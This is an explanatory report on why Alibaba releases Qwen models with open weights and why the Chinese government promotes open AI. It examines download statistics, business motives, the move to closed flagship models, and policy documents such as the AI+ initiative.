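# Alibaba's and China's official case for open-sourcing Qwen and other Chinese AI models

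## What is Qwen, and what does Alibaba release when it "open-sources" a model?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Its full Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen, often shortened to Qianwen. Most Qwen models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer questions and write prose or computer code. Newer ones also take in images and video. Alibaba lets anyone download many of these models for free and build products on them, and it sells access to other Qwen models as a service. The Chinese government promotes free release as national policy, and both it and Alibaba publicly defend the practice in China and abroad. They call it "open source", although Alibaba releases less than that term usually means.

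### What is in a release

On 4 December 2026 Alibaba published a model called Qwen4-35B-A3B. The release consisted mainly of files containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what the model produces in response to an input. "35B" means that the model has 35 billion weights, and "A3B" that roughly 3 billion are active at any one step, a design that reduces the computation needed to run the model. Alibaba released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows anyone to download, modify and commercially use the model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Qwen's page for the model on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, shows the licence beside the files. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot take this model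 back, but it has no obligation to release the next one on the same terms.

Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own computer or on rented servers, which is called self-hosting. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, mentions a compressed version that runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can handle. With self-hosting, the user's prompts (the questions and documents given to the model) need not go to Alibaba, which matters a good deal in the dispute over security. Alibaba also cannot raise the price of a copy that someone already has, or switch it off.

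Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, the much larger model it launched on 16 November. Customers reach it through Alibaba's own apps or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a prompt and get an answer back. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens, or word fragments, and $4.50 per million output tokens. The customer needs no special hardware, but every prompt passes through Alibaba's service, and the customer gets whichever version Alibaba is currently running. Any cloud company can also host an open-weight model and charge for access, as Alibaba plans to do with Qwen4-35B-A3B, but a customer unhappy with the host of an open-weight model can take the same weights elsewhere.

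Having the weights also lets people change them. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or sentences in a language that the original handles badly. It costs a tiny fraction of training from scratch, and the result is a derivative model. A Ugandan non-profit built one on Qwen that covers 68 African languages, according to People's Daily Online's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. Small add-on files of adjusted weights and compressed copies of a model can also count as derivatives.

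As Faisal points out, Alibaba did not publish the training data or training code for Qwen4-35B-A3B. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that many people consider both necessary for true "open-source" AI, but few developers release them. Without them, an outsider can test and alter a Qwen model but cannot rebuild it, check whether the answers to a benchmark were in the training data, or see what Alibaba filtered out. In ordinary software, "open source" refers to the human-readable instructions from which programmers build the program. Weights are closer to the finished program, although fine-tuning makes them much easier to modify than most finished programs.

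"Open-weight" is therefore a more exact term than "open-source". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a statistical study of who uses such models, also calls it the most precise term, because the study counts any set of weights on Hugging Face, whatever the licence or documentation. In fairness to Alibaba, a firm that wants to run and adapt a model has far more use for the weights and a permissive licence than for trillions of words of training text. The unreleased material matters mainly to scientists and auditors.

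### From Qwen-7B to Qwen 4

Alibaba released its first open Qwen models in 2023, beginning with Qwen-7B, which has seven billion parameters (another word for weights). In *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), the government of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, credits Alibaba as the first major Chinese technology company to release a home-grown large language model to the public. At the time, many Chinese laboratories were building on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta.

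Qwen2.5 followed in September 2024, with more than 100 models. Lambert and Brand treat it as the turning point after which developers increasingly chose Qwen over Llama as the base for their own models. Meinhardt and colleagues say the licence on the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models limited them to research. Qwen3, released in April 2025, carried the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads on Hugging Face. Qwen3.5 arrived in February 2026, and the Qwen 4 generation began in November with the closed Qwen4-Max. The first open-weight Qwen 4 model came less than three weeks later.

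Alibaba's totals count each size and variant of a Qwen generation as a separate model. The Qwen3 series alone has 66, by Lambert and Brand's count. A total in the hundreds therefore reflects a handful of generations, each released in many versions for different machines and tasks. That range is part of Qwen's appeal, since a developer can start with a version that fits on a phone and move to a larger one without leaving the Qwen family.

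### What the download figures measure

At the beginning of November 2026, Xinhua reported that the Qwen family had more than 470 open models, over 4 billion downloads and more than 330,000 derivatives. Other figures from that year seem hard to reconcile with these. In August, Alibaba told reporters by email that downloads had passed 3 billion. Rai (2026) wrote in Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen had accumulated them in the previous six months. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) gives the same number as an all-time total, as does *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article reprinted by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Hugging Face and independent researchers have published lower counts.

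| Qwen downloads | Period | What the count covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | All time, to January 2026 | Probably Hugging Face only | Hangzhou government |
| 942.1 million | All time, to the start of March 2026 | Hugging Face, language models only | Lambert and Brand |
| 2.045 billion | January to July 2026 | Hugging Face only | eWeek |
| Over 3 billion | All time, to August 2026 (six months in Bloomberg's version) | All platforms | CCPIT |
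| Over 4 billion | All time, to November 2026 | Presumably all platforms | People's Daily Online |

The August figure of 3 billion downloads is almost certainly an all-time total. Qwen had 700 million downloads by January, and Hugging Face recorded another 2.045 billion over the next seven months, which makes about 2.75 billion. The remaining quarter of a billion or so could plausibly have come from other platforms, chiefly ModelScope, which Alibaba founded and runs. If Qwen had drawn 3 billion downloads in six months, its all-time total would have been near 4 billion in August, and growth would have nearly stopped by November. If 3 billion was the all-time total, Qwen added roughly a billion downloads in under three months, which is in line with its earlier pace.

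Lambert and Brand's number is much lower partly because it stops at the end of February, and Qwen was growing fast. They also left out embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search engines) and image generators, both of which Alibaba publishes under the Qwen name. It is unclear how much of the gap each factor explains. Still, their count fits the Hangzhou figure well, since subtracting the 153.6 million downloads they recorded in February leaves about 790 million for the end of January. The numbers for 2026 are thus less contradictory than they look, and there is no good reason to suspect Alibaba of inventing its total.

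The total doesn't show how many people use the models, because Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated software. A test script that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user. The total can also undercount users, since a bank that copies a model once and serves it to ten thousand employees adds only one download. Small models inflate the total most. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six competing organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

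Measures of actual traffic produce a different ranking. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts on to many different models, counts the tokens each one handles. Among open-weight models there in January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek led with 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi came second with 27.2%. OpenRouter reports only the ten busiest models each month, which understates the use of a family like Qwen, whose traffic is spread over dozens of versions. It also misses people who run the models themselves. Lambert and Brand conclude that the available measures of use broadly follow the same trends as downloads. That seems right for the overall rise of Chinese models over American ones since the summer of 2025, but the 4 billion figure is close to meaningless as a count of Qwen's audience.

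Figures for derivative models need the same care. In August, when Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, 2.6 times as many as for Meta's models. Derivatives on other platforms could account for the rest, but Alibaba's method of counting is not public. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that Qwen derivatives grew by some 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that developers work on them steadily and not just after each launch. Lambert and Brand count more strictly, excluding models with five downloads or fewer and re-uploads that only repackage a model for home computers. Even so, 69% of the new derivatives they counted in February 2026 were based on a Qwen model. This is perhaps the most telling of the adoption figures, because fine-tuning a model takes deliberate effort, while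 a script can download one automatically.

### Qwen in research papers

Scientific papers provide another check, because researchers normally report which model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of about 21 million articles in the Semantic Scholar collection for the names of language models. Many matches were false. "Solar", for instance, is the name of a language model, but the word nearly always refers to the sun. Dunivin therefore trained classifiers to discard false matches and to separate papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one. Another classifier removed the now common disclosures that a chatbot helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers, dated from January 2023 to June 2026, in which researchers used a language model as a tool or studied one.

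Papers that compare many models are weak evidence of what researchers prefer, so papers that used a single model family are more informative. There were 16,125 of these in the first half of 2026. Of them, 7,097 (44.0%) used an open-weight family, including 3,544 that used Qwen. Qwen therefore made up 49.9% of the open-weight selections but only 22.0% of all single-family papers, about half the share of OpenAI's GPT family (44.2%).

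The classifier that judged whether authors had used a model was right 89% of the time in testing, which is good enough for shares of this size. Dunivin also sorted papers by model family, so a team that paid for a closed Qwen model through the API would presumably be counted as using an open-weight one. Geography matters more than either of these problems. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with an affiliated Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Qwen's place in science thus depends heavily on researchers in China, and Dunivin warns against reading the trend as a general turn towards open science.

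### Who makes the official case

Several parties argue publicly for releasing models like these, and their goals differ. Alibaba's case comes mainly from Joe Tsai, its co-founder and chairman, and Eddie Wu, its chief executive. Both answer to shareholders, and eWeek notes that having more Qwen developers could increase demand for the cloud computing Alibaba sells. Tsai's public language is loftier. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, he argued that "AI can only become universal via open source" and praised Chinese AI companies for looking beyond self-interest.

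The State Council, China's cabinet, and the ministries below it write the policy, including the August 2025 AI+ initiative to spread AI through the economy. They have to consider the whole industry. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, so the government's interest in openness does not depend on what suits Alibaba, and it could fade while Alibaba's remained. In the same brief, they judge that government support has contributed substantially to the success of these models, though it is not the only cause, and they see no guarantee that it will continue. The Foreign Ministry has the narrower job of speaking to other governments, and on this subject it mostly answers accusations.

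State media carry all these messages and tend to blend them. Xinhua's report from Wuzhen gave the figure of 4 billion downloads without a source. The figure appeared between quotations from Tsai, in an article that also covered a Chinese weather-warning system now used in eight countries and presented both as part of China's open-source push. A reader could easily mistake the number for a government statistic, but it is very likely Alibaba's own.

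## Why does Alibaba say it gives Qwen away, and does it still do so?

### Wu's plan for an "Android" of AI

Eddie Wu made Alibaba's fullest argument for openness on 24 September 2025, in his keynote at Apsara, the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud division in Hangzhou. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu expects large language models to replace operating systems such as Windows. He predicts that people will describe what they need in ordinary language and a model will write and run the software, which would raise the number of potential developers from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

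Wu also expects models to run on every kind of device. He compared today's use of models through an API to the mainframe era, when people worked at terminals connected to one shared computer. He thinks API access protects privacy poorly, responds too slowly for some tasks and leaves the model without long-term memory. He expects open models to "create far more value and penetrate far more scenarios" than closed ones, and wants Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era.

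Wu's point about devices does not fully justify free release. A phone maker needs the weights to run a model on its own hardware, but Alibaba could license them privately for a fee. His point about developers is a better reason, since nobody knows which of several hundred million people will find a valuable use for the model, and a free download lets all of them try.

Wu used the rest of the keynote to explain where the money would come from. He said each person may one day have dozens or hundreds of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) working around the clock, and all of them will need computing power. He predicted that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide would be large enough to supply it. Alibaba meant to be one of them, and had a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI infrastructure.

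Google runs Android in roughly this way, giving away the core system and earning money from the proprietary search engine and app store on most Android phones. Alibaba's approach is weaker in one respect, because a new Android phone usually leads its owner to Google's services, while a downloaded Qwen model has no link to Alibaba's cloud.

### Tsai's case, from Singapore to Wuzhen

Joe Tsai has argued for openness more often than Wu, and with a different emphasis for each audience. *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, reports that he said in Dubai on 13 February 2025 that the AI race "is not about who has the smartest kids" and that cheap, specialised models mattered more. A month later he told a CNBC forum in Singapore that AI applications would spread through open models, because small firms and individuals could build things that the technology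 giants had not imagined. He also said that the real contest was between open and closed models rather than between nations, according to Alibaba (2025). By then Alibaba offered both kinds of model. Since January 2025 it had been selling its most capable models, the Max line, without releasing their weights.

Tsai made the business case at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in early 2026, as summarised in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He argued that a company that only makes models struggles to earn money from an open one, while what he called a "full-stack" company, such as Alibaba or Google, also owns cloud infrastructure and applications, so it can give the model away and charge for something else. Tsai said that Alibaba was already making money from customers who train and run models on its cloud.

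At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, Tsai focused on sovereignty. European executives had given him many definitions of it, which he reduced to two worries: that a foreign government could switch off technology they relied on, and that they would lose control of their data. The first worry was topical because the US government had just banned the latest model from the American company Anthropic. Tsai argued that an open model addresses both worries because a company can download it, train it further on private data and run it without any contact with its maker. When the interviewer asked how Europe could trust China not to cut off access, Tsai replied "You can't", and advised Europe not to rely on a single source.

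That answer is candid, and it is a good one for a model the customer has already downloaded. But in the interview, transcribed in FindTube's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI*, Tsai also says that all the American players keep their models closed, which is wrong. OpenAI and Nvidia both publish open-weight models, as Lambert and Brand's download counts show.

Tsai made his broadest claim, that AI can become universal only through open source, in his Wuzhen speech of 3 November 2026. *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办？* (李, 2026) reports his supporting reasons, which are that open models cut research costs for small firms and are especially valuable for minor languages and developing countries. (Tsai also gave the figure of 4 billion downloads, so it is Alibaba's own.) The Ugandan model for African languages is a fair example of what he meant. But "only" goes too far, because closed models have also reached enormous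 numbers of people through free apps. Alibaba's own Qwen app, which people can use without downloading weights, had more than 100 million monthly users by February 2026.

His framing had also changed since Singapore, where he had described the contest as having nothing to do with nations. At Wuzhen, a state-backed event, he attributed the Chinese companies' shared choice of open source to the spirit of Chinese innovation, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier description.

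### How a free model is supposed to earn money

Giving Qwen away can make business sense because AI models and cloud computing are complements, meaning that people use them together and a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Alibaba pays to train a model once, and each extra copy costs it almost nothing. Developers who pay no licence fee can afford to try the model in more products. Each product needs computing power for any fine-tuning and for every prompt a customer sends. Some developers rent that computing power from Alibaba Cloud, which earns a margin on it. The giveaway is profitable only if the margin on this extra business exceeds the cost of training the model plus what Alibaba loses in API sales when people run the free copy elsewhere.

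The independence that makes Qwen attractive to European buyers also lets them rent computing from another company, which weakens the link between giving the model away and selling cloud services. In Paris, Tsai said that an open Qwen model "will have nothing to do with Alibaba" once a company had downloaded it, and added, "we have to figure out how we charge for it, but we can't." A few minutes later he said that users "could also buy compute from us", because Alibaba develops its infrastructure and models together and can run them efficiently.

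Alibaba's accounts are consistent with the theory but can't confirm it. In the quarter to September 2026, revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% to 61.0 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion), with an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that most of the AI-related part of Alibaba's cloud revenue in the spring came from leasing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run models. That is the kind of income Tsai described. But customers can also run DeepSeek's models on the chips they rent from Alibaba, so Alibaba would keep some of the benefit of free models even if only its rivals released them.

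Alibaba is also trying to sell more "model-as-a-service", in which customers pay for each token a model processes. Wu said on an earnings call in March 2026 that this would become a key driver of the cloud division, though it was still small and earned thin margins. Open-weight models give customers a reason to rent Alibaba's chips, but they also compete with its token sales, because any other host can offer the same models more cheaply. Alibaba therefore has less reason to release its best models the more it moves from leasing chips to selling tokens.

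Where a company operates probably also affects whether adopting Qwen leads it to rent from Alibaba Cloud. It is the largest cloud provider in China, so a Chinese company may well rent from it, while an American company has less reason to. When the interviewer in Paris asked about Alibaba's work with BMW and Siemens in Germany, Tsai answered that they were cloud customers in their Chinese operations.

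### What Alibaba gets from Airbnb

Airbnb, the American home-rental company, is a good test because its use of Qwen is large and unusually well documented. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and published their findings on 20 November 2026. Airbnb told them that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in May that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese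 AI* (2026).

Tsai's account of the business implies that Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen. The free model created demand for computing, but Airbnb pays an American provider for it.

Alibaba isn't giving up much money either. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries used 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which is a generous estimate, Airbnb would pay about $2.3 million a year at the list price of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newest flagship. Alibaba's AI products now bring in more than $10 billion a year, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), so a hundred customers like Airbnb would add only about 2%.

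The indirect benefits are harder to measure and may well be larger. Chesky said in an interview in October 2025 that Airbnb preferred "fast and cheap" Qwen in certain situations, which is better advertising than Alibaba could easily buy. Companies that use Qwen for free also aren't paying an American rival for the same work, and engineers who know Qwen may choose a paid version later. Switching can be slow: DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. But Chesky told Bloomberg that Airbnb mainly uses a variety of open models, including American ones, so it doesn't seem very loyal to Qwen.

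Alibaba has since tried to charge companies that sell access to its open models. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 under a custom licence. A business that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate agreement with Alibaba once its revenue passes $50 million a year, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba has also been negotiating a share of revenue from large hosts, according to Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models*. A company like Airbnb, which uses a model for its own customer service, could still run Qwen3.8-Max for free, but a large provider that sold it access to the model would have to pay. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) describe this kind of change more strongly, concluding that "the monetization phase has begun". That is a fair description of Alibaba's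 largest open model, but the smaller ones still come under Apache 2.0, which has no such condition.

### Which models are still open

On the day Wu promised an Android for AI, Alibaba also launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, but did not release its weights. Geopolitechs' introduction to the keynote mistakenly calls the model open-source. Alibaba's account of the conference, Alibaba (2025), places the new flagship next to Wu's statement that "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen". Neither Wu nor Alibaba seems to have meant that commitment to cover every Qwen model.

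The commitment came under strain in March 2026, when Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a prominent advocate of open release, resigned along with several colleagues. Alibaba had been planning to split the Qwen team into separate units, reducing the part Lin managed. Wu approved the resignation on 5 March and told staff in a memo that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy. The company was also trying to work out how much it was losing in API sales because of its free models, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026).

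Alibaba then released three closed models in quick succession that spring: Wan2.7-Image for pictures, Qwen3.5-Omni for text, sound and video, and Qwen3.6-Plus for coding. Chang reports in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* that Alibaba said it had not abandoned open source and would release smaller open models. In April the Financial Times offered an explanation, reporting that senior managers had pressed Lin over the resources used to train open models, especially after rival Chinese laboratories released models that beat Qwen at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the newspaper that Lin's team had focused too much on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

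That remark contradicts what Tsai told the Dubai audience two months earlier. It comes from one anonymous person, and Alibaba declined to comment. The same person said that Alibaba would keep releasing advanced open models in some areas. But the article's account of Alibaba's priorities fits what the company did next. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes another closed flagship, and The Executive Brief's *Alibaba’s $0.40 Qwen moves closed, multimodal AI closer to every workflow* reports that the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus is closed too. Qwen's dated release list on GitHub, a code-sharing site, goes from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, with no open Qwen3.7 model.

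| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.5, eight sizes | February and March 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus | Mid-2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open in a reduced version, custom licence |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
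| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Qwen3.8-Max is the one real exception to the pattern. Alibaba began selling it through the cloud at the start of August and published the weights on 12 August, the first time it had done so for a Max model. The free version handles only text, and on the download page for the weights, Qwen recommends the paid version for image input and other features. The free version still ranked second among open-weight models on one widely used index at launch. Competition is the most likely reason for the release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, had published a stronger open model, Kimi K3, a few weeks earlier, and Alibaba risked losing its standing with developers.

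The exception lasted one generation, and Qwen4-Max is closed again. Alibaba promised to open the small and medium-sized Qwen 4 models instead, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026), and Qwen4-35B-A3B was the first of them. The closed model is substantially cheaper to use on Alibaba's internal test of office work, where the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, as Stan reports. A European company that wants Qwen4-Max has to send its prompts to Alibaba through an API, the same arrangement that Tsai criticised American companies for in Paris.

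### What Wu says now

Openness has become less prominent in Wu's speeches to customers and investors. At Apsara on 22 September 2026, a year after the Android keynote, he spoke about "machine thinking" and a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Tsai talked about moving from technological breakthroughs to "value creation". Neither mentions open models in the remarks quoted at the top of the press release, Alibaba (2026). Alibaba also announced Qwen Intelligence, a service that lets phone makers build Qwen-based agents into their devices. It is perhaps the closest thing yet to an Android for AI, and Alibaba presented it as a product for businesses.

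Wu's opening remarks on the earnings call of 19 November covered the cloud, chips, models and shopping but did not mention open source, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). The omission probably means little, since investors mostly ask about revenue and Alibaba released another open model two weeks later. Investors had good reason to ask about revenue, because the division that contains Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter, three times as much as a year earlier and more than the cloud business earned. Alibaba blames higher spending on AI and the cost of running the Qwen app, but its published figures don't show how much of the loss comes from open models.

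On that call, Wu also doubted that an app could keep its users for long without a distinctive, stronger model of its own, and said that apps built on the same model are very easy to replace (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*). An operating system, by contrast, succeeds when thousands of competing products share it. Alibaba now has popular apps of its own to protect, and by Wu's reasoning they need a model that competitors can't download.

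## Why does the Chinese government promote open models, and how firm is its support?

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is consistent with Chinese policy. The government urges companies, universities and its own officials to support open source, but its main AI policy doesn't require anyone to release model weights. Beijing has its own reasons for wanting open models, but in 2026 it began drafting export controls on some of the technology behind them.

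### What the AI+ initiative asks for

The main policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council issued as Document No. 11 in August 2025. Its headline adoption targets are a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, according to the English translation of State Council (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The document gives no method for measuring this rate and doesn't favour open models over closed ones for reaching it.

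In its single paragraph on open source, the State Council tells officials to support communities where developers share models, tools and datasets, and to set up ways of evaluating and rewarding contributions. It encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' course credit and staff achievements. That could help a little, since work such as improving a shared dataset often earns little academic recognition. It also offers support to companies, universities and research institutes that explore new ways of using open source. In a separate passage on global cooperation, it tells officials to push for AI technology to be "open-source and accessible" and to help developing countries build up their own abilities.

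The State Council addressed this policy to provincial governments, ministries and agencies, so even its firmest wording binds officials, not companies. It set no budget, deadline or quota for open models, and Alibaba can follow the policy while keeping its flagship model closed. In the same document, the State Council also tells officials to strengthen intellectual property protection and to develop "Model as a Service", the pay-per-use business that Alibaba now wants to expand.

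Much of the practical support comes from local governments. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

### From the five-year plans to Wuzhen

Chinese officials were promoting open source well before Qwen existed. China's 2017 AI development plan encouraged open-source platforms. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, made open source part of national digital strategy and called for wider sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). In July 2025, a month before AI+, China's Global AI Governance Action Plan extended the idea to collaboration across borders.

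Later policies apply AI+ to particular industries or repeat its message. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, in CSET's translation, aim for a "globally leading open-source and open" ecosystem by 2027, alongside 1,000 advanced industrial agents and two or three "ecosystem-dominating enterprises". Luong finds the same emphasis on open development in the draft of the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. President Xi Jinping endorsed open development in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, urging China and the world to encourage "open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing".

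Open source was the official theme of the November 2026 Wuzhen summit, where Tsai made his broadest case for it. About 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions attended, according to People's Daily Online, and the organisers built a pavilion for open-source products. Some speakers favoured limited openness. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on the Qwen language model, argued that many researchers have ideas but lack computing power, and that opening small and medium-sized models lets them run experiments cheaply. That is a fair defence of what Alibaba now does, but it doesn't justify opening the largest models. Wang Jian, director of the research institute Zhejiang Lab, proposed rules for opening models, code and data in layers, according to Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper.

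The policy has lasted about nine years and is unlikely to end suddenly, but it has lasted partly because it is vague. Officials could honour almost all of these documents even if China's labs kept their best models closed.

### Cheaper AI at home

The simplest official reason is faster adoption. A factory or hospital that starts from a free Qwen model pays no licence fee and can adapt the model to its own work in days or weeks. China's AI companies also save money this way. DeepSeek used a Qwen model as the base for one of its smaller reasoning models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned another Qwen model to caption videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, according to Luong.

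The Chinese government has a reason to want open models even when Alibaba loses from them. When DeepSeek or ByteDance builds on Qwen, China avoids paying twice for the same expensive training, but Alibaba has helped a competitor.

The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622, according to Luong's figures from a database run by the research group Epoch AI. China's State Council Information Office gave a much higher figure for China in July 2025, 1,509. Luong warns that some counts treat every fine-tuned variant as a new model, which may explain much of the difference.

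Outside developers also improve the models after release. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with their fine-tuned versions on standard tests and found that the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because among thousands of fine-tuned versions a few will score well by luck or because they were trained for the test. Still, a company that needs a model for one narrow job only has to find one good version.

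However, Chinese authorities also spread AI by subsidising access to models through APIs, which works just as well for closed models. The goal of wider adoption therefore gives Beijing good reason to favour open models but little to insist on them.

### Resilience under US controls

The second reason is self-reliance. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. Luong's figures for 2025 show the effect on the largest training runs. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, used about 33 times as much computation in training as Qwen3-Max, the Chinese model with the largest training run in the comparison. Sharing models lets many Chinese companies benefit from one training run. Tsai's point in Paris about foreign cut-offs applies to Chinese companies too.

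Jin and colleagues argue that US restrictions made openness more attractive for these reasons. They point to Huawei, which developed the open operating system OpenHarmony after losing access to parts of Android. They also counted GitHub "forks", the copies developers make of a software project to work on it, around major US policy events. Forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards techniques that save computing power, such as compressing models.

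The gap between the two countries is large, but the Chinese rise amounts to only one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. The effect of the 2022 controls is also hard to isolate, because ChatGPT appeared the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers, and either could have led them to seek models they could run themselves. Jin and colleagues say only that their results are "consistent with" a response to US policy.

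Beijing wrote open source into the 14th Five-Year Plan before the US chip controls of 2022, so those controls can't have started the policy. Earlier American restrictions on individual companies such as Huawei may have contributed. Most plausibly, US pressure gave Beijing a stronger reason to pursue something it already wanted.

### A Ugandan model and the Global South

The third official reason is access for poorer countries. In its AI+ initiative, the State Council calls AI an "international public good", and state media's favourite recent example is the Ugandan language model that Sunbird AI built on Qwen. In *Sunflower*, Akera describes two earlier versions, based on Qwen 3, that understood most of Uganda's languages better than any previous model. Large AI companies put most of their effort into widely spoken languages, and Akera argues that a team focused on one region can cover the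 rest more efficiently. Open weights make that possible, because Sunbird could adapt Qwen without training a model from scratch or persuading Alibaba to work on Ugandan languages.

Sunbird AI's more recent version, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, covers 67 African languages by Sunbird's count, one fewer than Xinhua gave. Sunbird describes it as a preview whose weights will still change and asks people not to build working products on it yet. Xinhua's example is therefore genuine, but the version with the widest coverage was unfinished.

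Sunbird has also released Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*|a version named after Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google.

The benefit therefore comes from open weights, wherever the developer is based. Chinese companies add to it by giving teams like Sunbird more models to choose from, often large and capable ones.

Beijing gains influence in return. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Russia. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through international groupings such as the African Union. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes these moves as an effort to win over the Global South and shape international AI rules, and argues that the effort would have little success without good, cheap Chinese models. The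 models are just as useful in Uganda whatever Beijing's motive, but the motive gives Beijing a reason to favor some countries over others.

### The case that openness serves industrial dominance

Luong's more critical reading is that China's open models strengthen its hold on manufacturing through two feedback loops. In the first, a lab releases a model, other developers adapt and improve it, and labs use what they learn in the next release. In the second, Chinese factories and logistics companies use small versions of these models for tasks such as spotting defects on a production line. This generates data that nobody could collect from the internet, and companies use it to improve the models, which can then handle harder tasks. US chip controls have little effect on the second loop because small models need relatively little computing power.

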